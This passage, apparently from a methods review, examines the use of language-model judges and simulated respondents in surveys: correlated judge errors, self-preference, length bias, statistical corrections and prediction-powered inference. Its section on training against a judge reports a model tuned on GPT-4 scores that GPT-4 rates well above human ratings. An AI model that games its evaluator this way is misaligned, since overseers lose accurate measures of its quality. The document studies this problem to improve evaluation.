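*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the correlation between the errors of nine judge models from seven families. The judges had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, which is similar to deciding whether two survey answers express the same opinion. The average correlation was 0.39, so the panel was worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could never raise this above 1/0.39 = 2.6.

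All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced less than one such case. When they all agreed, they were right 91 percent of the time. The panel was right on 72.0 percent of the items and its best member on 71.8 percent. On a second dataset, the best member was 6.5 points more accurate than the panel. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen, so some of these errors may be on items where people also disagree.

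Asking one judge the same question several times helps even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) repeatedly asked the same model to pick the better of two answers. The errors had correlations of 0.944 to 0.972 for Qwen3 models and 0.664 to 0.706 for MiniMax models. Across all panels of this kind, predictions that assumed independent errors were typically wrong by 7.8 points, compared with 0.8 for predictions that allowed for the correlation. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3 percent of the time with one vote and 48.2 percent with five, though even independent votes don't help a judge that is wrong more than half the time.

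Mixing models from different companies only partly solves the problem. The mixed panels that Yang and colleagues tested also did worse than independent judges would have. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and that varying the model families or prompts did not remove the shared errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three language models repeated another judge's wrong verdicts on medical answers 56 percent of the time, about twice the rate expected if their errors were independent.

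In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) found that a vote among judges from five model families was at least as accurate as the individual judges. A panel is therefore useful when a researcher doesn't know which judge is best, but unanimous agreement among its members is much weaker evidence than it seems.

### Preference for familiar text

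One proposed reason that judges accept wrong answers is self-preference, the tendency of a model to favour its own output. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without being told which model had written them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other models did, and all eight models showed the effect. Differences in answer quality can't explain this gap, because it compares different models' rankings of the same answer.

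Self-preference also affects yes-or-no verdicts, which are closer to deciding whether two answers match. Pombal and colleagues used criteria that software could check. When code had failed a test, six of the twelve judges were over 50 percent more likely to pass it if it was their own than if an unrelated model had written it. On simple writing instructions, such as avoiding commas, the effect was generally smaller and statistically significant for only two judges. On a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria, the two Llama judges were harsher on their own answers than on other models'.

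Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that some of judges' apparent preference for their own answers may be incompetence, because a model that can't solve a problem may also fail to recognise a wrong solution, whoever wrote it. They checked how often judges favoured another model's equally wrong answer, and only about half of the earlier findings they re-examined remained statistically significant. On reading questions, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 34 percent of being the better answer, but it gave other models' wrong answers a higher one.

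Judges may be responding to familiar content or wording rather than recognising their own work. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had judges score selections instead of generated prose, so writing style could not affect the scores. Self-preference disappeared when the judges weren't told the source, but labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score. Ansari and colleagues cite a finding by Wataoka and colleagues that judges rate text more highly than people do when the judge model can easily predict it.

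There is good evidence of self-preference in other fields, but its size in survey simulation is unknown. It's most likely to matter when the same model simulates the respondents and judges the answers. Using a judge from another model family keeps a model from scoring its own answers, but their wording may still be familiar to the judge if the two models have related training data.

### Reward for fluency and length

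People often answer open questions in a few words, while language models tend to write complete, polished sentences. A judge that rewards length and fluency could therefore score simulated answers too highly. Yang and colleagues tested this by adding harmless filler to answers. Their measure of how much the filler swayed the judge was 0.547 when the judge was the smallest Qwen3 model and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models. Ansari and colleagues describe an experiment by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues in which some judges gave long medical answers high scores even when the answers were to unrelated questions.

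This is good evidence that length can outweigh content, especially for weaker judges. The evidence on fluency is less clear. If fluency misled judges, it should produce a halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality raises the scores for others. *LLM Judges as Raters* found a halo effect in essay scores, but no convincing sign that it was larger than among trained human raters. Fluency could therefore raise a judge's scores without making them higher than people's. A researcher can test for an effect of length in a survey simulation by shortening the simulated answers without changing the opinion and checking whether the scores fall.

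### Stereotypes shared by simulator and judge

The judge and the simulator may also have learned the same exaggerated associations that Chen and colleagues found in simulated answers, in which case the judge would rate a stereotyped answer as accurate. This could matter most when the judge is given only the profile, because comparison with the respondent's real answer would reveal the mistake.

No published study appears to have isolated this effect for survey respondents, so it remains a hypothesis, though research on related questions offers some support. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) reviews studies in which telling a model to take a group's perspective activated stereotypes about that group. However, *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4-mini agreed with human annotators about which texts contained stereotypes almost as well as the annotators agreed with each other. The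 model can therefore identify stereotypes when asked to, but it may still accept them when judging whether an answer fits a profile.

Human raters may also contribute to the gap. In *The Impostor is Among Us* (2025), participants trying to tell human-written personas from AI-generated ones mistook some human-written personas for AI output because they seemed stereotypical. If human raters mark down stereotyped answers, the judge's scores will be higher than theirs even if the judge treats all answers alike.

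An experiment could test the hypothesis using only answers from real people, so that neither style nor self-preference could affect the result:

1. Pair each respondent's answer with another person's answer that expresses a different opinion. Every pair is then a false match.
2. Show each pair to the judge with two different profiles, one that makes the second answer stereotypical and one that makes it unusual. For an answer opposing a higher minimum wage, the profiles might describe a conservative and a liberal.
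3. Compare how often the judge accepts the same pair with each profile, and have human raters do the same task.
4. Repeat the test without showing the respondent's own answer, and ask whether the person in the profile gave the second answer. Include some genuine answers so that "no" isn't always correct.

The two versions of a pair differ only in the profile, so any difference in acceptance must come from the profile or from chance. If the hypothesis is right, false acceptances will be more common with the stereotypical profile, and the increase will be larger for the judge than for people. With about 400 pairs per profile, a study would have roughly an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in false acceptances from 40 to 50 percent.

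### Training on the judge's scores

Tuning a simulation to score well with an automated judge can produce errors that the judge misses. In an early example, *SOTOPIA-π* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) trained a small Mistral model to pursue goals in conversations such as negotiations, using practice conversations that GPT-4 had scored highly. On a set of difficult tasks, GPT-4 then gave the trained model 5.71 out of 10 for reaching its goals, while people gave it 4.29. An agent based on GPT-4 itself, without this training, got 5.89 from GPT-4 and 5.25 from people. The gap between GPT-4's scores and people's also grew as training progressed.

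The models are old, but the same mechanism would apply to newer ones. Training removes the faults the judge detects and leaves the others, so the judge's specificity is lower on the errors that remain. A researcher who tries twenty prompts and keeps the one with the highest automated score runs the same risk to a lesser degree.

### Correcting the judge's score

If the researcher knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity, the first formula can be solved for the true match rate:

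θ = (p + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

In the example, this gives (0.675 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.275/0.55 = 0.50, which is the true rate. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, which also miss some cases and flag some healthy people. To estimate *s* and *c*, the researcher has human raters label a calibration sample of answers that the judge has also scored.

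The correction makes the result less certain. Lee and colleagues give this approximation for the variance of the corrected rate:

[ p(1 − p)/n + θ² s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − θ)² c(1 − c)/m₀ ] / (s + c − 1)²

Here *n* is the number of answers that only the judge scores, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the numbers of true and false matches in the calibration sample. Suppose the judge scores 2,000 answers and the calibration sample has 100 true and 100 false matches. The uncorrected rate would be 67.5 percent with a margin of error of 2 points, and the corrected rate would be 50 percent with a margin of 10 points. If the judge scored an unlimited number of answers, the corrected rate's margin would only fall to 9.6 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the calibration sample.

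Estimating the match rate directly from the same 200 human labels, without a judge, would give a margin of 7 points, so the judge in the example is not worth using. If sensitivity and specificity are equal and half the answers match, both must exceed about 0.85 before the corrected score beats direct human rating with the same number of labels. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on people's votes between two chatbot answers. None was good enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was on another benchmark. Choi and colleagues paired eight models as judges and answerers. Only 6 of 56 pairs met the standard on text questions, and none did on questions with images.

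The closer *s* + *c* is to 1, the more the correction magnifies every error. At exactly 1, the judge accepts true and false matches equally often, so its score contains no information and the formula divides by zero. The correction can also give impossible results. With a specificity of 0.60, any reported rate below 0.40 becomes negative. Lee's team sets such values to zero, but a clearly negative rate suggests the estimate of *s* or *c* is wrong.

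### Errors by human raters

The correction treats the human labels as the truth, but human raters make mistakes too. They get tired, and they may misread the sarcasm or slang of a group they don't know. They also disagree, especially on open-ended tasks. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), a judge's scores correlated at 0.58 with the average of three human raters on an image task with a clear target, but at only 0.17 and 0.16 on two open-ended writing tasks. The raters also agreed less with each other on the writing tasks, so the low correlations don't show that the judge scored badly.

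The choice of rater can reverse a conclusion. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026) describes a system that simulates witness testimony. Neither of two practising attorneys found the real testimony more plausible overall than the simulated testimony. A third evaluator, who had helped develop the system, picked out the real testimony in 90 percent of the items. An automated judge that recognised the simulated testimony as well as this evaluator did would look too strict if the attorneys' ratings were the standard.

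Rater errors also distort the estimates of *s* and *c*. Suppose that human raters correctly label 90 percent of true matches and 90 percent of false ones, and that their mistakes are unrelated to the judge's. In the example with 1,000 answers, the raters would label 500 as matches, 50 of them wrongly. The judge would accept 447.5 of the 500 on average, so its apparent sensitivity would be 0.895 instead of 0.95, and its apparent specificity would be 0.545 instead of 0.60. Both estimates would be too low because some of the raters' mistakes would be counted as the judge's.

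With these figures, the correction still gives 0.50, but only because the raters' errors happen to cancel when half the answers match. In general, it gives the share of answers the raters would have accepted. If just 20 percent of the answers matched, a new calibration sample from that simulation would produce a corrected rate of 26 percent, while reusing the old estimates of *s* and *c* would produce 12.5 percent. Lee and colleagues show that a calibration sample can be reused when the match rate changes, but their proof requires correct human labels.

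The distortion runs the other way if people and the judge make the same mistakes. When both accept a fluent but wrong answer, it counts as a correct acceptance, so the judge looks better than it is and the correction leaves the error in place. Choi and colleagues show how to adjust for rater error, but their method needs the raters' own error rates and assumes that people and judges err independently given the true answer. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) suggests that this assumption is roughly but not exactly true. In a study of summaries, the difficulty of scoring a summary for people correlated only weakly (0.28) with its difficulty for judges. Having several raters, including some who belong to the group in question, resolve their disagreements reduces rater error directly.

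### When the judge's errors differ between groups

Applying the same correction to all respondents can make demographic groups appear to differ when they don't. Suppose the simulation matches half of the answers in each of two equally large groups, and the judge's sensitivity is 0.95 for both. Its specificity is 0.60 for group A but 0.40 for group B, perhaps because people in group B word their answers in ways that the judge misclassifies. A calibration sample that combines the groups gives an average specificity of 0.50.

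| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True match rate | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| Judge's score | 67.5% | 77.5% | 10 points |
| Corrected with the combined specificity | 39% | 61% | 22 points |

The correction gets the overall rate right but more than doubles the false gap, because it divides the difference between the groups' scores by 0.45. A researcher would conclude that the simulation works much better for group B, when the judge is actually worse at spotting errors for that group.

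Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found an error of this kind when comparing two language models instead of two groups of people. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was really 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the judge and one calibration for both models, the corrected scores put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval from 19 to 49 points. The judge was much worse at checking Gemma's answers, for which *s* + *c* − 1 was 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen's. Calibrating the judge separately for each model removed the false result, but the new interval ran from Gemma being 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

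Fiedler recommends reporting *s* + *c* − 1 for each model, and the difference between models, before trusting a shared correction. The same check works for demographic groups, but it requires human labels from every group. At 200 labels per group, eight groups would need 1,600 labels. With the judge from the first example, the corrected difference between any two groups would still have a margin of error of about 15 points.

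## Correcting simulated results with a small human sample

Human answers can correct a simulated survey, much as human labels can correct an automated judge's match rate. A few hundred real people answer the same questions, and the researcher uses their answers to estimate the simulation's error. Correcting for that error removes the bias, but it usually saves few interviews.

### Two uses of human answers

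Hullman and colleagues contrast two ways of using human data. In heuristic validation, researchers show that simulated and human answers agree on some questions and then treat them as interchangeable on others. In statistical calibration, researchers treat simulated answers as biased measurements and use human answers to the same question to remove the bias.

Hullman's team rejects heuristic validation for confirmatory research, which tests hypotheses stated in advance. They base their argument on two conditions from an econometric analysis, *Large Language Models* (2024). One is that the model's training data must not include the questions under study or similar ones. A model trained on published results will match human answers more closely on old questions than on new ones. Since most companies don't publish their training data, a researcher can usually rule out this overlap only by using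 questions written after the training ended.

The other condition is that replacing human answers with simulated ones must not change the quantity being estimated, and high accuracy doesn't guarantee this. In the first section's invented poll, one simulation got total support exactly right but more than doubled the age gap. Hullman and colleagues cite a computer experiment by Egami and colleagues in which labels that were 90 percent accurate biased a regression estimate by roughly 30 percent. The 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 percent of the time. To show that the condition holds for a new question, a researcher would need the human answers that the simulation was meant to replace.

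Successful replications are weaker evidence than they seem, because a simulation that produces significant effects in almost every case will reproduce most of the real ones. In the largest test that the team reviews, language models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81 percent of the main effects from 156 published experiments. But they also produced significant results for up to 83 percent of the effects that were not significant among people.

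Researchers can generalise from tested questions to untested ones by listing every question they care about, drawing some at random and putting those to people. The average agreement between simulated and human answers on the drawn questions is then a fair estimate for the whole list, but it doesn't show which of the remaining questions the simulation gets wrong.

Hullman and colleagues still accept uncorrected simulations for the exploratory uses described earlier and for deciding which old findings to test again, but they warn that small effects are easy to get wrong even then. In one set of simulated experiments, a model correctly predicted the direction of 10 out of 12 effects and missed two of the smaller ones.

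### Prediction-powered inference

The best-known form of calibration is prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. It has three steps:

1. Simulate an answer for each of a large number of profiles, *N*, and take the average.
2. Have a smaller number of real people, *n*, answer the question, and simulate an answer for each of them too. Subtract each person's simulated answer from their real one and average the differences.
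3. Add the two averages.

If *f* is a simulated answer and *Y* a human one, the corrected average is

(1/N) Σ fⱼ + (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − fᵢ)

where the first sum covers all the profiles and the second covers the real people. The same steps work for a gap between two groups. In this invented example, 500 people answer and the simulation covers 10,000 other profiles.

| | Share in favour | Gap between two groups |
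|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 10,000 profiles | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Human, 500 people | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Simulated, the same 500 people | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| Human minus simulated | −0.08 | −0.26 |
| Corrected | 0.52 | 0.14 |

The simulation more than triples the gap, but the correction removes nearly all of the exaggeration. The corrected share is the human 0.50 plus 0.02, the difference between the two simulated shares. The corrected gap is likewise the human 0.12 plus 0.02. In both cases, the 0.02 is the simulation's estimate of how the 500 people happen to differ from the larger population. If every simulated share were 20 points higher, the corrected share would still be 0.52.

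Prediction-powered inference also works for regression coefficients. In large samples, a researcher can correct Spearman's ρ with the same sum and use a bootstrap to find its margin of error.

### How many interviews the simulation saves

A corrected estimate can be less precise than one based on the human sample alone. In the example, the 500 human answers give a margin of error of 4.4 points. If simulated and human answers correlate at 0.2 across individuals, the corrected share has a margin of 5.6 points, because subtracting a poor prediction from each human answer adds noise.

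A later version, known as PPI++, gives the simulation a weight λ between 0 and 1:

corrected average = human average + λ × (simulated average for all profiles − simulated average for the human sample)

Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, set out how to choose the weight. The variance of the corrected average is

Var(Y − λf)/n + λ² Var(f)/N

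The second term almost vanishes when there are many simulated answers. The first is smallest when λ = Cov(Y, f)/Var(f), the slope from a regression of human on simulated answers. With that weight, and provided it lies between 0 and 1, the variance becomes

Var(Y) × (1 − r²)/n

where *r* is the correlation between people's real and simulated answers. The human answers alone have a variance of Var(Y)/n, so the simulation shrinks it by the factor 1 − r². The effective sample size, the number of people who would give the same precision without a simulation, is therefore n/(1 − r²).

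| Individual-level correlation | What 500 people are worth |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 521 |
| 0.5 | 667 |
| 0.7 | 980 |
| 0.9 | 2,632 |

A correlation of 0.2, the average for the digital twins described earlier, lets the simulation replace 21 interviews. If an interview costs $20, that saves about $420. These figures assume an unlimited number of simulated answers. With 10,000 profiles and a correlation of 0.7, a sample of 500 people is as precise as a sample of about 938 would be without the simulation, and the margin of error falls from 4.4 to 3.2 percentage points.

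A simulation's bias doesn't affect these savings. If every simulated answer were exactly one point too high, *r* would be 1 and a handful of people would be enough to correct it. If the model gave everyone the true average, its average would be correct but it would save no interviews. Ye and Yoganarasimhan found examples of this among 68 questions from the Twin-2K-500 dataset. On questions about anchoring, where an irrelevant number influences people's estimates, the twins were more accurate than on most other tasks, yet the best weight averaged 0.01. Giving the simulation full weight failed to reduce the variance on 58 of the 68 questions, and the best weight was zero on 26. Using the best weight for each question reduced the variance by an average of 4.1 percent.

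The researcher also has to estimate the weight from the human sample, which adds some error. *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that, for normally distributed data, PPI++ is more accurate than using the human answers alone only above a minimum sample size. If the simulated and human answers are uncorrelated, PPI++ always does worse.

A simulation improves the estimate of a gap between groups only if its answers correlate with the real ones within each group. In the invented poll from the first section, one simulation gave every younger person a yes and every older person a no. Its overall correlation with the real answers is 0.4, so it would make an estimate of total support from 500 people as precise as one from 595. A pollster could get the same benefit by weighting the sample by age. But if the human sample shows an age gap of 0.40, the corrected gap is 1.00 + (0.40 − 1.00) = 0.40, the same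 as the human figure. The simulation doesn't improve this estimate because it gives everyone in an age group the same answer.

The savings in real surveys have been modest. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, tested 37 opinion questions from the General Social Survey and 46 health questions from another large American survey. They predicted answers from demographics and used over three million census-style records as the additional profiles.

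| Gain in effective sample size | Health | Opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Averages, best language model | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| Averages, statistical model trained on earlier surveys | 12.2% | 7.5% |
| Demographic coefficients, best language model | 0.3 to 0.7% | 1.3 to 3.3% |
| Demographic coefficients, statistical model | 5.6 to 8.3% | 1.3 to 2.7% |

A gain of 2.8 percent is equivalent to adding about 100 people to the General Social Survey's 3,544 respondents. The coefficients measure how answers differ by sex, age, education and race, with the other three traits held constant, so they are the closest evidence on demographic associations. The language model's main advantage is that it needs no earlier answers. Its predictions of people's self-rated health correlated at 0.44 with their answers, about the same as those of a statistical model trained on 1,000 people. The statistical model reached 0.33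 when trained on only 100 people.

Jessica Hullman's team describes a similar result for moral dilemmas, in which adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones provided no more information than 11,275 human decisions would alone. Language models may reduce the amount of human data needed by more when they label free text than when they invent answers. Hullman notes in *Validating language models as study participants* that survey answers are often noisier than the labels people give to text.

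A survey team can reduce error further by varying how many people answer each question. Ye and Yoganarasimhan make that number proportional to the square root of the variance that remains after correction, so a question with four times the variance gets twice as many people. They used a model trained on other questions to predict this variance from each question's wording. In Twin-2K-500, the average squared error fell by 11.4 percent, compared with 3.6 percent when every question got the same number of people. In a 2024 election survey, it fell by 10.5 percent instead of 1.5 percent. Much of this gain probably has little to do with the simulation, because questions that divide people need more respondents anyway.

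### What the correction assumes

The most important assumption is that the human sample represents the target population, either directly or after weighting. If the 500 people are volunteers whose support for the law is 10 points higher than that of otherwise similar people, the corrected share will also be about 10 points too high, however many profiles the researcher simulates. Wei and Zhu stress that prediction-powered inference doesn't correct for people who decline to take part.

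The large set of profiles must also describe the same population and record traits in the same way. If the census counts a two-year college course as a degree and the survey doesn't, the simulated averages will differ for that reason alone, and the difference will carry over into the corrected figure. Researchers can partly check for this by comparing the two simulated averages. In the example, 0.60 and 0.58 differ by less than one standard error, so there is no sign of a mismatch. This check would not detect a mismatch in something the profiles leave out.

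Both sets of simulated answers must use the same model, prompt and question, and the researcher must choose these without looking at the human answers used for the correction. Otherwise, the simulation will fit those people unusually well, and the correction will be too small. The confidence intervals are reliable only in reasonably large samples. A survey of 500 people may include 20 from a small minority, which is too few to correct the result for that group.

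### A test with 100 people

*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tested the correction on three questions. One asked Americans what they had eaten in the past day, and the researchers calculated the average number of calories from the answers. The other two, from Pew Research Center's panel, asked people to compare their standard of living with their parents' and to rate how well Supreme Court justices keep politics out of their decisions. Four small or inexpensive models simulated the answers, and 100 people provided the human sample. The table shows the error across the three questions as a percentage of the true average.

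| How the model produced answers | Uncorrected | Corrected, full weight | Corrected, best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic profiles | 55.6% | 11.2% | 4.3% |
| Profiles with a summary of past answers | 50.8% | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| Training on earlier rounds of the same survey | 34.7% | 7.3% | 2.8% |
| Training on other survey questions | 86.2% | 19.1% | 3.5% |

The correction clearly works, but mostly because of the human answers. The best weights for the simulated answers averaged between 0.05 and 0.3, depending on the question, so the corrected figures were mostly the averages of 100 people's answers. Those averages would have been unbiased without any simulation. The gain in effective sample size is a better measure of what the models added. With the best weight, it ranged from 1 to 14 percent and was highest for the food question when profiles included a summary of past answers. With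 full weight on the simulated answers, the effective sample was on average 32 to 43 percent smaller than the human sample alone, depending on the method.

Krsteski and colleagues asked how to divide 1,000 human answers between training the model and correcting it. The same answers can't serve both purposes, because a model's errors on its own training examples are unusually small. On the food question, the error was lowest with 200 answers for training and 800 for correction. Using 800 for training gave the largest gain in effective sample size, but also more bias and a much less certain result. The team recommends keeping 60 to 80 percent for correction. Training on all the answers gives the best simulator for follow-up questions, but leaves none to correct the results.

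A single correction for the whole population can make one group's results less accurate. In the food survey, it reduced the error for men from 13.9 to 8.7 percent but raised the error for women from 4.6 to 7.3 percent. Each gap between groups therefore needs its own correction, as in the invented example.

### When the human sample is unrepresentative

*Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to correct estimates of how a population would rate an AI system's replies when the available raters differ from that population and some have dropped out. A language model supplies persona ratings, which are scores it gives while playing a rater with certain demographics.

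The method combines two models. One predicts each human rating from the persona rating, the rater's traits and the content. The other estimates the weight for each human rating that makes the sample resemble the target population. The corrected average is the average prediction for the target population plus the weighted average prediction error among the human raters.

A survey example shows why this helps. Suppose that half the population is young, but 80 percent of the human sample is.

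| | Young | Old | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human support | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Predicted support | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Human minus predicted | −0.10 | −0.30 | −0.20 |

In the unweighted sample, the average error is 0.8 × (−0.10) + 0.2 × (−0.30) = −0.14, so the corrected share would be 0.56. Giving each age group half the weight makes the average error −0.20 and the corrected share 0.50, which is right even though the predictions are poor. If the predictions had been right for both groups, the errors would have averaged zero with any weights. The method is called doubly robust because either good weights or good predictions are enough. The precise condition is that the product of the weighting model's error and the prediction model's error must shrink fast enough as the samples grow, so two fairly good models can also be enough.

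The method fails if both models are poor. It also requires people with the same recorded traits to give the same ratings, on average, in the sample and in the population. If young people who join online panels have different opinions from other young people, weighting by age won't help. Weighting also can't replace a group that is missing from the sample.

Guerdan and colleagues tested the method on ratings of the harmfulness of 300 real conversations with an AI system. They varied the mismatch between raters and population, the dropout rate and the quality of the persona ratings. The method's 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true average 86 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent for PPI++, but were three times as wide. Because 86 percent is below the intended 95, the intervals are still too narrow, and the method only partly corrects for a poor sample. The persona ratings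 in this test were human ratings with added errors, though the method also outperformed an improved version of PPI++ when the ratings came from real language models.

### The order of checks

A survey team can apply these methods and the earlier tests in the following order. Stopping means relying on human answers for that result, though the simulation may still be useful for drafting questions.

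1. Write down the target population, the results to estimate and the largest acceptable error for each. Stop if the team can't reach a sample of that population, because it would have no way to correct the simulation.
2. Choose the model and prompt using a pilot sample of perhaps 100 people. Try several wordings and reverse the answer options. Stop if a harmless change reverses an important demographic association.
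3. Fix the model and prompt, then survey a new sample. Stop if a group that the results will describe is missing or too small, or if weighting can't make the sample resemble the population.
4. If the answers are free text, have human raters score a random selection from every group. Stop using the automated judge if its sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1 in any group, and use human ratings instead.
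5. Compare the simulation's answer distributions, group gaps and values of ρ with the human ones. Don't publish an uncorrected result if its error could exceed the limit set in step 1. If a demographic lookup table predicts people's answers better, use the table in the correction instead of the language model.
6. Calculate the individual-level correlation, within groups if the result is a gap, and the effective sample size. Stop if the extra interviews would cost less than the simulation.
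7. Compare the simulated average for the human sample with the one for the large set of profiles. Stop if they differ by more than chance allows, and find out how the two populations differ.
8. Calculate the corrected result with the best weight and publish it next to the human one. If its confidence interval is no narrower, publish only the human result. Return to step 2 whenever the model or the questions change.
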